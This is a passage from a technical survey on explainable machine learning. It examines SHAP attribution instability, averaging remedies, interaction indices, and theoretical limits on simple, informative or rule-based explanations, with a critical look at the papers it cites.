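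first mover: 1/(2 − ρ²)  other feature: (1 − ρ²)/(2 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.9, ρ² is 0.81, so the shares are 1/1.19 = 0.84 and 0.19/1.19 = 0.16. Their ratio is 1/(1 − ρ²) = 5.26.

The measured ratio was 1.99 with one-split trees in XGBoost, a boosting program. Much of the gap between this and the predicted ratio comes from assuming that a tree captures all of a feature's signal. A single split only divides the examples into "high" and "low", which preserves 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Multiplying ρ² by this fraction lowers the predicted ratio to about 2.1.

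Even with the correction, the formula is inaccurate for deeper trees. The measured ratio was 1.30 for trees three levels deep and 2.49 for trees ten levels deep. Even at a correlation of 0.3, where the original formula gives 1.10, the ten-level trees had a ratio of 2.23. The formula also applies only to pairs of features, whereas the experiment used groups of five, for which the assumed shares would add up to 1.48. Lean cannot detect these problems because the proof takes the shares as an axiom, and Lean checks only that 5.26 follows from them. Caraker and colleagues describe these numbers as order-of-magnitude predictions.

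The mechanism itself has better evidence. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, found that credit became steadily more concentrated on one feature of a correlated group as a single model grew more trees. When they divided the same number of trees among independent models and averaged the attributions, the concentration stayed flat. A single model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible rankings of all the methods they tried, so using a bigger model does not solve the problem.

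Lasso can keep both of two correlated features. It minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. With unlimited data and two standardised features that have correlation ρ and the same true weight β, it gives each feature the weight β − λ/(1 + ρ), provided that is positive, so the ratio is 1. The claim by Caraker and colleagues that Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, which would make the ratio infinite at any positive correlation, is therefore too strong. Lasso does often drop one of two features when their correlation is close to 1 and data are limited, because a small chance difference between them is then enough to push one weight to zero.

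Random forests train each tree separately on a random resample of the data, so no feature gains an early advantage across the whole forest. Caraker and colleagues estimate that the ratio exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of trees, so quadrupling the trees halves the excess. Adding trees helps a ranking with a tolerance, but a strict ranking still has to order two nearly equal numbers. The trees also share one training set, and if that set happens to favour income, adding trees will not remove the bias. The paper reports no experiments on its Lasso and forest predictions.

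### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. For each model, they ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, using the same examples for every model trained on a dataset. They examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. A pair's flip rate is the share of models that rank it in the less common order. They counted a dataset as unstable if any of these pairs had a flip rate above 10%, and 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

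With 20 models, a pair's measured flip rate exceeds 10% only if at least three models rank the two features in the opposite order from the majority. A pair whose true flip rate is exactly 10% meets that threshold only 32% of the time. Caraker and colleagues conclude that the survey had low statistical power, that 68% is a lower bound, and that the true figure is probably 75–85%.

The survey is good evidence that many datasets contain some pair of features whose order is unstable. It does not show that most rankings are unreliable near the top, because a single false alarm is enough to make a whole dataset count as unstable. If a pair has a true flip rate of 5%, three or more models will reverse its order 7.5% of the time. Among 30 such pairs, if they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 90%. False alarms may also explain part of the difference between small and large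 datasets, since more features form more pairs.

Correlation alone does not make a pair of features unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, while another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance had a flip rate of 2%. Real loan records contained three groups of correlated features but no unstable pairs. The paper is inconsistent about how much two features' effects must differ for their ranking to be stable. With effects of 1.1 and 0.9 and a correlation of 0.9, it reports a flip rate of 48% in one experiment and zero in another. Conditional replacement of missing features does not help stabilise the ranking if the two features have equal effects and the same causal position.

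Loan applicants can notice when a feature ranking is unstable. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used.

In an independent study, *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) split each dataset at random 100 times, retrained a wide range of models and compared the top-ranked features. The rankings were markedly less stable than the predictions. More accurate models did not have more stable rankings, and no method was the most stable on every dataset. On one genomic dataset, the top features of a forest whose importances came from shuffling one feature at a time had an average overlap above 0.9 across splits, while every other method scored below 0.3. Because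 the study changed the training data as well as the random choices in training, its results do not isolate the effect of the seed.

SHAP rankings can change even without retraining, because SHAP usually estimates its values from a random sample of background examples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied retraining and sampling separately on four datasets, with 100 background examples per run. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, which had fewer than 1,000 people each, while sampling caused more on the two large ones, which had about 45,000 each. They also found that the numerical distance between two explanations can be small even when the top-ranked features change. A test of retraining stability should therefore use a fixed or large background sample and compare the rankings directly.

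### Averaging over retrained models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. It ranks features by their average importance over M independently trained models. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the gap between two features from σ to σ/√M, so the average has the wrong order with probability Φ(−Δ√M/σ). Keeping this below 5% requires

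M ≥ 1.645² · σ²/Δ² ≈ 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

A trial run of five models gives rough estimates of Δ and σ. If Δ is 0.5σ, 11 models are enough. For the two measures of tumour size, Δ was about 0.15σ, which requires about 120 models.

Caraker and colleagues report that this pair's flip rate fell to 30% with 25 models and to zero with 50, which looks much better than the formula predicts. The rate was probably zero because they trained only 50 models in total, so there was only one average of 50 models and no other average to compare it with.

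For truly interchangeable features, Δ is zero, and no number of models is enough. The theorem that DASH gives such features a tie assumes a balanced ensemble, in which each feature is the first mover equally often. An ensemble of 25 models, the recommended size, cannot be balanced for two features because 25 is odd. In practice, the ties come from a statistical test that treats two features as tied if their average gap is less than 1.96 standard errors. The test wrongly separates identical features about 5% of the time, and when M is small it also ties many features that differ.

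The full DASH procedure trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the inaccurate ones and keeps up to 30 that rely on different features. Much of this is optional, because plain averaging over seeds achieves most of the gain in stability. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found an average rank correlation between repeated runs of 0.977 for both DASH and plain averaging, compared with 0.958 for a single tuned model. On the breast cancer data, the average was 0.93 for DASH, about 0.86 for plain averaging and 0.38 for single models.

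### Keeping only what good models agree on

Laberge and colleagues object that averages still suggest an order for every pair of features. In their example with five networks, the averaged attributions put the second feature above the first, although the two play the same role in the data. They propose instead a partial order that ranks one feature above another only if every model with a sufficiently low loss does so. In the example, this order leaves the first two features unranked relative to each other, but places both above the third, and the third above the fourth.

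Every relation in the partial order provably also holds in the rankings produced by averaging attributions or ranks, but those rankings include some relations that the partial order omits. The partial order keeps a relation only if it holds in every acceptable model, so one model can remove a relation that holds in thousands of others.

The result depends on how much extra loss counts as acceptable. In the loan example, with ideal weights of 1.5 for income and 0.5 for savings and a correlation of 0.9 between them, giving the two features equal weight raises the mean squared error by at least 0.05. The partial order therefore ranks income first if the limit on extra loss is below 0.05, and leaves the two incomparable otherwise. Computing what all acceptable models agree on is also hard. Laberge and colleagues can do it for linear and additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests,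 but not for neural networks.

### Narrowing the set of models

A lender could also make the training procedure less arbitrary, most crudely by switching off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns. Every seed then gives the same model and ranking, but new data can still reverse the order of two features. When Caraker and colleagues removed this randomness but trained each model on a different 80% of the breast cancer data, 45 pairs were still unstable, compared with 67 when only the seed varied.

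It is better to choose among the good models by a defensible criterion. An elastic net, for instance, tends to spread weight over correlated features. Other methods search the Rashomon set for a model with a desired property, such as the least discrimination. The lender could also remove one of two redundant features, at the risk of losing useful information. Each of these choices changes the model, whereas DASH leaves the lender's model as it is.

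Constraints on a model's internal structure might have a similar effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with eight billion parameters, trained to pass its predictions through a layer of human-understandable concepts plus a remainder that the concepts don't capture. This constraint rules out many models that would predict equally well. But two models can weight the same concepts differently, so only repeated training runs could show whether the attributions are stable.

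### One deployed model, or what the data support

Whether any of these remedies is appropriate depends on what the explanation is about. The lender used one particular model to refuse Alice. If that model was 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂, her income counted against her more than her savings did. Averaging the attributions over both seeds gives income and savings equal weight. This result is more stable, but it misdescribes the model used to refuse her. A saved model with a fixed explanation procedure gives her the same reasons every time, and Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to it. The lender could still use the average to learn that its choice of main reason was arbitrary.

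The same distinction weakens the claim that SHAP-based audits for discrimination are a coin flip when features are correlated. Suppose two auditors examine models trained with different random seeds, and only one finds that the model relies heavily on postcode. Both may be right, because the models differ. The audit is unreliable only if an auditor draws conclusions about models they did not examine.

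A scientist who wants to know which genes predict a disease isn't interested in any single model, so some form of aggregation makes sense. But aggregating models retrained on the same data removes only part of the uncertainty. Caraker and colleagues combined seven simulated samples with seven training seeds and measured how much of the variation in feature importance came from each source. For single models, 41% came from training and 38% from the sample. With DASH, the shares were 16% and 74%. The scientist therefore also needs to resample the data, as Gan and colleagues did. Even a ranking that is stable under resampling describes what the models use, which may include features with no association with the disease.

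### Are there only two families of method?

Caraker and colleagues go further and claim that every possible method belongs to one of two families. Methods that follow a single model give total but unstable rankings, while averages such as DASH give stable rankings that contain ties.

Ranking the features alphabetically is a simple counterexample. This ranking is total and perfectly stable, and for interchangeable features it contradicts half of the models. It belongs to neither family, because it is too stable for the first and lacks the ties required for the second. The proof excludes such methods as suboptimal, but that is a judgement about their value and doesn't show that they don't exist. A more sensible version averages over many models and uses alphabetical order only to break ties. That could suit a lender whose software needs a strict order, as long as the lender tells applicants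 which reasons were tied.

The bound that rules out perfect stability for the first family is also very weak. For 20 features in groups of five, it only caps the expected rank correlation between two models at 0.991.

The proof also excludes methods that return probabilities, confidence intervals or sets of answers, and some of these are reasonable alternatives. One method in the paper's experiments ranks two features only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. At a correlation of 0.9, it ranked about 22 of 40 pairs with a flip rate of 3.1%, while DASH had a flip rate of 3.7% on all 40. Caraker and colleagues assign the confidence-interval method to the first family, even though their theorem defines that family's rankings as total.

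## Must a simple explanation misdescribe a complex model?

Even a perfectly stable attribution is hard to use if the model has fifty features. Applicants like Alice want a few reasons, so somebody has to leave the rest out.

Suppose ten features each add one point to an applicant's score, relative to the baseline. An explanation that keeps three of these contributions and sets the rest to zero accounts for only 3 of the 10 points. To satisfy additive completeness, it would have to give those three features an average of 10/3 points each, more than three times what they contribute. If sparsity allows at most three features, no explanation of this model can satisfy sparsity and additive completeness while also reporting correct contributions.

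The loss is smaller when a few features dominate. If the top three contributed nine of the ten points, a list of three would account for 90%. But such percentages can mislead when contributions have opposite signs. With contributions of 1, 1, 1, 5 and −5, the first three features account for the whole change of 3 points. An explanation that lists only those three is sparse, additively complete and correct about every feature it lists, yet it omits the two features with the largest effects. A short list is safer if it also gives the total absolute size of the omitted contributions, which is 10 points here.

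A concise explanation is not necessarily a good one. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling their values. On two measures that reward attributions concentrated on few features, the damaged version scored better about two-thirds of the time. Researchers who replace a network's layers with sparser substitutes face a similar trade-off between size and accuracy.

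### A model that no additive explanation fits

An explanation can also keep every feature and still lose information, because it treats the features' effects as separate. The standard example is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Let the bits be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. An additive explanation of the whole model has the form

g(x) = a₀ + a₁(x₁) + a₂(x₂)

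Every such function satisfies g(0,1) + g(1,0) = g(0,0) + g(1,1). For exclusive-or, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0. The four errors e = f − g must therefore satisfy

e(0,1) + e(1,0) − e(0,0) − e(1,1) = 2

The sum of the squared errors is smallest when each error has size 1/2, so the mean squared error is at least 1/4. The constant 1/2 reaches this minimum, which equals the variance of the model's output, so the best additive explanation explains none of the variance. A single interaction term explains all of it, because the output is (1 − z₁z₂)/2 when z₁ and z₂ are the same bits coded as +1 and −1.

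Shapley values still add up correctly for each input. With independent replacement, both features get −1/4 at (1, 1) and +1/4 at (1, 0). But x₁ = 1 then gets −1/4 or +1/4 depending on the other bit, so a user cannot apply the explanation of one input to the next.

### Poor explanations and non-additive models

Most models lie somewhere between the loan model and exclusive-or. Selbæk and Hammer measure where with the additive share of the model's variance:

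additive share = 1 − E[ (f(X) − f_add(X))² ] / Var(f(X))

where f_add is the best additive approximation. The share is 100% for the loan model and 0 for exclusive-or. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with independent features that have mean 0 and variance 1, it is 2/3.

When features are independent, partial dependence curves give f_add, the best additive approximation. The curve for income shows the model's average output when one sets everyone's income to a given value and leaves their other features unchanged. Centring each curve at zero and adding their sum to the model's average output gives f_add. This works because, for independent features, setting income to a value gives the same average as looking only at people who have that income. Whatever the curves leave unexplained then averages zero at every value of every single feature. It is therefore uncorrelated with any function of one feature,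 so no adjustment to the curves can reduce the error.

Selbæk and Hammer use this additive share to tell whether an explanation fits badly because it is poor or because no additive explanation could fit the model. They turn each explanation into a predictor by adding up its feature effects, fitting only the overall level. For SHAP and LIME, they first average the attributions over people with similar values of a feature. The score is R², the share of the model's variance that the predictor reproduces on new data. If the score is far below the additive share, a better additive explanation exists. If both are low, the model depends on interactions, and switching to another additive method will not help much.

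This reading requires independent features. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, both average zero, and f = x₁x₂. Whenever x₂ = x₁, the model equals x₁², which a single curve fits perfectly. But both partial dependence curves are flat, because v·x₂ averages zero for any fixed v, so the formula gives a share of 0 instead of 100%. On the real data, 48% of the scores for methods other than partial dependence exceeded the supposed ceiling.

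Selbæk and Hammer suggest a quick check, which is to reweight the curves by least squares and see whether the fit improves. In simulations with independent features, reweighting changed the score by at most 0.4% for three of the four kinds of model and slightly worsened it for random forests. With a correlation of 0.85 between features, reweighting improved the score by 4% to 59%.

On 13 real datasets, the average R² was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. Reweighting raised LIME's score to 0.76, which means that much of its error was in the size of the effects rather than their pattern. On simulated data with independent features, partial dependence beat SHAP on all five designs, as the theory requires, but only by 0.005.

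Interactions also mattered little for predicting the actual outcomes. On the classification tasks, the black-box models had an average AUC of 0.917, where AUC is the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. The predictor built from SHAP reached 0.895, and an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes reached 0.900. Selbæk and Hammer take this as support for keeping the accurate black box and explaining it. The figures support using the additive model at least as strongly, since its AUC is only 0.017 lower and its curves describe the model exactly.

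### Interaction indices and their axioms

The obvious remedy for exclusive-or is to report interactions. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), Baseline Shapley gives 0 to each bit, although changing either one would flip the output. An interaction index gives +1 to each bit and −2 to the pair. These numbers also sum to the output change of zero, but they show that each bit alone raises the output by 1 and that the interaction cancels both increases.

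Everyone can agree on these numbers for two features, but disagreement starts when the model has interactions of a higher order than the explanation allows. An example is f = x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, explained using only single features and pairs. The output is 1 when all three features are present and 0 for every smaller coalition, so the explanation has to assign a three-way effect to single features or pairs, where it doesn't belong.

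Two well-known indices do this differently. Both extend Shapley's four axioms to interactions, with linearity in place of additivity, and each adds one more axiom to get a unique answer. The Shapley–Taylor index requires that an interaction among too many players to report be assigned entirely to the largest groups the explanation allows, which are pairs here. Faith-Shap requires the numbers to be the best weighted least-squares fit to the earnings of all coalitions.

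| | Each feature | Each pair | Implied earnings of one feature | Implied earnings of two features | Implied earnings of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| True earnings | | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Faith-Shap has half the total squared error of the Shapley–Taylor index (1/6 against 1/3) but, unlike that index, gives each feature a negative number even though no feature ever lowers the output. Each index is the only one that satisfies its own five axioms, and the two indices disagree here, so no index satisfies all six axioms from the two sets.

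Including interactions also makes an explanation less sparse. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, so an explanation of order two, which covers single features and pairs, contains 210 numbers. Such an explanation can still account for none of a model's variance. This happens when the model outputs 1 if an odd number of three random bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

### Attributions to groups of features

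*Sum-of-Parts* attributes the output to groups of features, which can contain more than two features. Its case against single-feature attributions uses a monomial, the product x₁·x₂·…·x_d of d bits that all equal 1. Setting one or more of them to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. A single-feature attribution predicts a fall equal to the sum of the deleted features' attributions. The deletion error is the gap between the predicted and actual fall, and the total deletion error is the sum of these gaps over every set of deletions.

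The paper shows how to find the smallest possible total for a given d and conjectures that it grows exponentially. A short argument confirms the conjecture. The features are interchangeable, so averaging an attribution over all reorderings of the features never raises the total error, and some best attribution must give every feature the same number. For even d, the number 2/d is optimal, and the total error is

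C(d, d/2) − 1

where C(d, d/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the features. That is 1 for two features, 251 for ten and 184,755 for twenty.

The number of possible deletions grows even faster than these totals, so the average error per deletion falls from 0.33 with two features to 0.25 with ten and 0.18 with twenty. The exponential bound proves that no single-feature attribution passes every deletion test, but it doesn't prove that the error on a typical test is large.

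Insertion tests, which start from nothing and add features, are even easier to pass. The product stays at 0 until every feature is present, so attributing zero to every feature is wrong only for the full set. An explanation with no content therefore gets a nearly perfect grade. For sums of two monomials, *Sum-of-Parts* again conjectures that the minimum total error grows exponentially, but its fitted curve puts that error at only about 200 for 20 features, spread over roughly a million sets.

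A group attribution describes the monomial exactly by giving the group of all d features a contribution of 1, which drops to 0 when any feature is removed. For any model, assigning the whole change in output to a single group of all the features is additively complete and as short as possible, but it only repeats the output. Useful groups have to be small, and someone has to choose them from the 2^d − 1 possible groups. *Sum-of-Parts* trains networks that learn their own groups and build their predictions from them. Like multiplicative smoothing, this explains a new model instead of the user's original one.

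### Accurate here, wrong elsewhere

A simple explanation can also describe the model only near the input in question. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods do this. Each fits a linear function to the model in some neighbourhood of the input, but they differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. To generate the neighbourhood, SmoothGrad adds random noise to the features, Integrated Gradients shrinks the whole input towards zero, and LIME and KernelSHAP switch off random sets of features.

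Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns any class G of simple functions, such as the linear ones. The distance from the model to the class is the worst error of the best member:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x of error(f, g, x) ]

If an explanation g* is accurate in one neighbourhood of x₀, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d(f, G). The proof is short:

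1. Find the input x′ where g* has its largest error.
2. Take the straight line from x₀ to x′ as the second neighbourhood.
3. The largest error on this line is the error at x′, which is the largest error of g* anywhere. No member of G has a largest error below d(f, G), so neither does g*.

For the photo website's function x², with x between −1 and 1 and error measured by absolute difference, the best linear function is the constant 1/2. It is off by at most 1/2, so d(f, G) = 1/2. The tangent at x₀ = 0 is the constant 0, which is almost exact near 0 but off by 1 at x = 1.

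The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second "neighbourhood" may extend to the far end of the input space, and the argument applies equally to an explanation that is bad everywhere. If the model belongs to G, the distance is zero and the theorem imposes no constraint. The theorem is still a useful warning that nobody can identify the best local explanation without first choosing the neighbourhood.

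Han and colleagues illustrate this with a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They changed the features each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output moved, counting less movement as better. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when noise was added.

This pattern is real, but it has a simpler cause than the theorem. In a linear model with weights wⱼ, setting feature j to zero changes the output by wⱼxⱼ, while adding noise to it changes the output by wⱼ times the noise. A method that returns contributions (wⱼxⱼ) therefore does better on the first test, and a method that returns slopes (wⱼ) does better on the second, even though a linear function fits the model perfectly everywhere. Han and colleagues report consistent results across their models, which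 included a linear regression.

### Kolmogorov complexity

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an explanation as a function g of any form, linear or not, that approximates the model f and is simple enough to understand. The complexity K(g) is the Kolmogorov complexity of g, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

The central result, which Rao calls the complexity gap theorem, is that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition. If g and f agreed on every input, the same program would compute both, so their complexities would be equal. Rao makes the same point with his theorem that a perfect explanation needs exactly K(f) bits.

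When an explanation differs from the model on one input, the difference may be too small to matter. Suppose a lender scores customers by x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is savings, but adds 0.001 points for a randomly chosen half of its two million customers. Any program for this model has to record who gets the bonus, which takes about two million bits. The explanation "income plus savings" is much shorter and is never off by more than 0.001 points.

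Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of what people can understand. A network with a billion parameters that has learned to add income and savings has very low complexity, because a one-line program computes the same function. But a few lines of code can also generate numbers in which no reader would see a pattern. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a regulator could not use it as a test.

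Rao's theorem on random functions is more informative because it bounds the size of the error. It concerns a function that assigns a random yes-or-no output to each of the 2ⁿ possible settings of n bits. Rao claims that, almost certainly, every explanation shorter than about 2ⁿ − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The proof works by counting the short programs and bounding the chance that any of them is wrong on fewer than a quarter of the inputs. This establishes the claim for programs of up to about 0.18·2ⁿ bits, because there are too few of them for any to be likely to succeed.

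The theorem is false for longer explanations. An explanation that lists the correct output for 60% of the inputs and answers "no" for the rest needs only a little more than 0.6·2ⁿ bits, and it is wrong on about 20% of all inputs. Even the corrected theorem applies to models with no pattern, whereas a trained model is useful because it has found a pattern.

For smooth models, Rao divides the input space into small boxes and stores one output per box. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, the output changes no faster than the input, and the explanation may be off by up to 0.1, then 64 boxes are enough for two features, but ten features take about a trillion. He concludes that explanations of models with many features have to be enormous.

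That conclusion needs a lower bound, and the box construction gives only an upper bound. A linear model with ten features can be described with ten weights and a constant instead of a trillion boxes. Rao states a lower bound for every smooth function, but it fails for a constant function, which a very short program reproduces perfectly. Some smooth functions need very long descriptions, but being smooth and having many features isn't enough to show that a particular model is one of them.

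### Can a law require simple and accurate explanations?

Rao also claims that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error all at once. Rao argues that capable models can be arbitrarily complex, and that the error of any understandable explanation grows with the gap in complexity between the model and the explanation until the error is no longer negligible.

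The second step doesn't follow. Rao's bound is the smallest amount by which any single output could change, and it does not depend on the gap. For a model that outputs a score, this amount is essentially zero. For a yes-or-no decision, a single wrong answer counts as the maximum error, but only if one judges an explanation by its worst input. The lender with the secret bonus is a counterexample to the general claim, because the two-term explanation stays within 0.001 however long the list of customers is.

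For any limit on length and any reasonable limit on error, some conceivable models, such as random functions, will still have no explanation that meets both. A law requiring a short, accurate explanation of every possible model would therefore be impossible to satisfy. But a law could instead forbid high-stakes uses of models that lack such an explanation, which would restrict capabilities only where the conflict exists.

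Existing laws also probably don't require the impossible. Rao's main example is Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which by his account requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. That is much weaker than requiring a short program that reproduces the model on every input. Rao's practical proposal is better than the theorem behind it. He wants regulators to specify, for each purpose, which inputs an explanation must cover, how much error is tolerable and what form the explanation may take.

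### Informative explanations

An explanation can be accurate and still add nothing to what the user knows. "Your score is 4" is perfectly faithful to the lender's model, but Alice has already seen her score. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how far an explanation narrows down the models the lender might be using.

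Let F be the class of models that Alice considers possible. Her score narrows it to F_predict, the models in F that would give her that score. The explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the models that would give her both the same score and the same explanation. The explanation is informative if F_explain is less complex than F_predict:

Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

Here Rₙ is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. Draw n inputs x₁, …, xₙ from the data and toss a coin for each to get a label σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then

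Rₙ(F) = average of [ max over g in F of (1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

A single function has complexity 0, since it matches random labels no better than chance. A class of models with outputs from −1 to 1 has complexity 1 if it can fit any labels.

The simpler requirement that an informative explanation rule out at least one model is too weak. A decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. Learning that the gradient is zero at Alice's input rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly there, and the remaining trees can do everything that the full class could.

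If Alice knows that the model is linear, the gradient is as informative as possible, because together with her score it identifies the model exactly. The gradient is not informative if she knows only that the model is differentiable. We can bend any differentiable model that fits some random labels and gives Alice her score, changing it only in a tiny region around her input, until it has the required gradient there. This doesn't change its output at any of the n sampled inputs, so the class of possible models can fit random labels just as well after the explanation as before it. This argument relies on changes close to the input, whereas the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues relied on changes far from it.

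SHAP looks harder to defeat, because it averages the model's output over a large part of the data. But with independent replacement, Alice's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on its output for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers. A deep enough decision tree can fit the random labels in boxes so small that they contain no such input. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several methods:

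| Explanation | Not informative if Alice knows only that the model is | Informative if she also has |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable, or a polynomial, or close to a linear function | limits on the slope and on how fast it changes, or on the polynomial's degree and coefficients |
| SHAP with independent replacement | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | a limit on the depth of the single tree |
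| A rule that usually gives the same decision | a decision tree of any depth | a limit on the depth, or a guarantee that the rule has no exceptions |
| An input with the opposite decision | a decision tree of any depth, or continuous, or differentiable | a limit on the depth, or a guarantee that no closer input has the opposite decision |

The limits on depth work only when n is large enough. The guarantees in the last two rows help because they fix the model's decision throughout a region. A guarantee about a single input would not help, because a random sample from a continuous distribution has zero probability of containing that input.

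A limit on how fast the slope changes would let Alice bound the effect of a raise. Suppose the lender tells her that the slope for income is 1 and guarantees that it changes by at most 2 for each extra $10,000. She then knows that earning $1,000 more would raise her score by between 0.09 and 0.11 points. For a raise of $10,000, she knows only that the gain is between 0 and 2 points. Without the guarantee, she could not rule out a dip like the second lender's.

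The paper's title is slightly misleading, because the theorems concern what the user knows about the model, not how complex it is. Suppose a lender's model is x₁ + x₂. If Alice knows only that the model is differentiable, its gradient is uninformative by this definition. She would also learn nothing from the gradient if she already knew that both slopes were 1. Günther and colleagues say explicitly that they measure the complexity of classes of functions, not of single functions.

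The conclusion that nobody can learn anything tangible from an uninformative explanation goes too far. If a lender tells Alice that it would approve her with $27,500 each in income and savings, she has learned a way to get the loan. Under the definition, this explanation is uninformative in a rich class because it fixes the model's decision at only one input, but that may be the only input she cares about. Additive completeness also lets her work out the model's average output from her SHAP values and her score, even if the model is a tree of unlimited depth.

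The definition can also be too broad, because it counts any reduction in complexity, however small. A gradient therefore remains informative even when the guaranteed limit on how fast the slope changes is too high to be useful. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet measure how much information an explanation contains. They also note that people have built accurate image classifiers whose slopes change slowly, so the restrictions need not rule out capable models.

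Günther and colleagues doubt that current explanations of single decisions are adequate under the AI Act, whose Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. The theorems cannot settle that legal question, since the answer depends on what the explanation is supposed to let people do. They do show that a lender could add a certified limit on how fast the slope changes, or a rule without exceptions, to let applicants draw conclusions about inputs other than their own. Without something like this, applicants have to trust that the model is well behaved, with no evidence from the explanation.

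## Which properties conflict for rule and counterfactual explanations?

A rule without exceptions and a statement of what would have changed the decision both consist of feature values instead of numbers. Logic alone can therefore often settle which demands on such explanations conflict. Amgoud and Cooper illustrate this with a small classifier that predicts where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

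| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

A **sufficient reason** for a decision is a set of values from the input that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if dropping any value would lose the guarantee. "Hot" is a minimal sufficient reason for the beach. On a mild day with a friend who climbs, neither value alone guarantees the mountain, so the only sufficient reason is the two together.

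A **necessary reason** is a set of values without which the decision would have been different. The global version requires that no input lacking these values gets the decision, as with "hot" for the beach. The local version requires this only of inputs that differ from the actual one in exactly the listed features. For the mild day with the climber, "mild" is a local necessary reason, because changing only the temperature changes the decision to the beach or the cinema. "Climbing" is also a local necessary reason, but the two together are not, because changing both can give a freezing day with a skier, when the decision is again the mountain.

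### Do four axioms leave only one method?

*Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* is about global explanations, which give reasons for a whole class of decisions. Its core values are the global necessary ones. The mountain has no core values because its two cases share no value, so a method that cites only core values cannot give a non-empty reason for it, as with the college's refusals. Citing only core values also conflicts with exhaustivity, the axiom that every value that can make a difference to the class must appear in some reason. Such a method would leave out "mild", which can make a difference to the mountain but is not core.

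The paper's other main result is that the only method satisfying all four of its axioms is the one that lists every minimal sufficient reason. Three of the axioms force every reason to be sufficient. Suppose a method gave "mild" as a reason for the class "mountain". "Mild" also fits a mild day with a reader, whose class is "cinema". Some reason for "cinema" must fit that day too, so reasons for two classes would fit the same case, which the axioms forbid. The fourth axiom, irreducibility, rules out superfluous values, so only minimal sufficient reasons remain.

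The theorem's last step, that the method must list every minimal sufficient reason, fails. Suppose a lender approves homeowners who have a steady job and renters who have a guarantor. "Steady job and guarantor" is a third minimal sufficient reason, because it guarantees approval whether or not the applicant owns a home. A method can leave it out and still satisfy all four axioms, since every approved applicant already fits one of the first two reasons. The axioms therefore allow more than one method, and singling one out requires a further axiom against omissions. The omission matters to a homeowner who has a job and a guarantor and is thinking of selling, because only the third reason shows that she would still qualify.

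The conflict with core values survives this correction, because the only core value for college admission, passing the exam, does not guarantee admission.

### Explanations drawn from a sample

Confirming that a rule has no exceptions requires considering every possible input, which is rarely feasible for a large model. LIME and Anchors (a method that searches for if-then rules) use only a sample of inputs. Amgoud and colleagues ask what guarantees are still possible when a method relies on a sample.

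Suppose the sample contains three of the nine cases: mild and climbing (mountain), mild and reading (cinema), and hot and reading (beach). The method should give every case at least one explanation, use only values from that case, and include nothing that is superfluous on the sample. It should also be coherent, so that explanations of different decisions never fit the same case, even one outside the sample. These four demands are incompatible:

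1. No explanation can fit a sampled case with a different decision. That case has an explanation of its own, which also fits it, so the two would clash.
2. "Mild" therefore cannot explain the mountain, because it fits the cinema case. "Climbing" can, and adding "mild" to it would be superfluous, so the explanation must be "climbing".
3. In the same way, the explanation of the beach must be "hot".
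4. Both explanations fit a hot day with a climber, so the method is not coherent.

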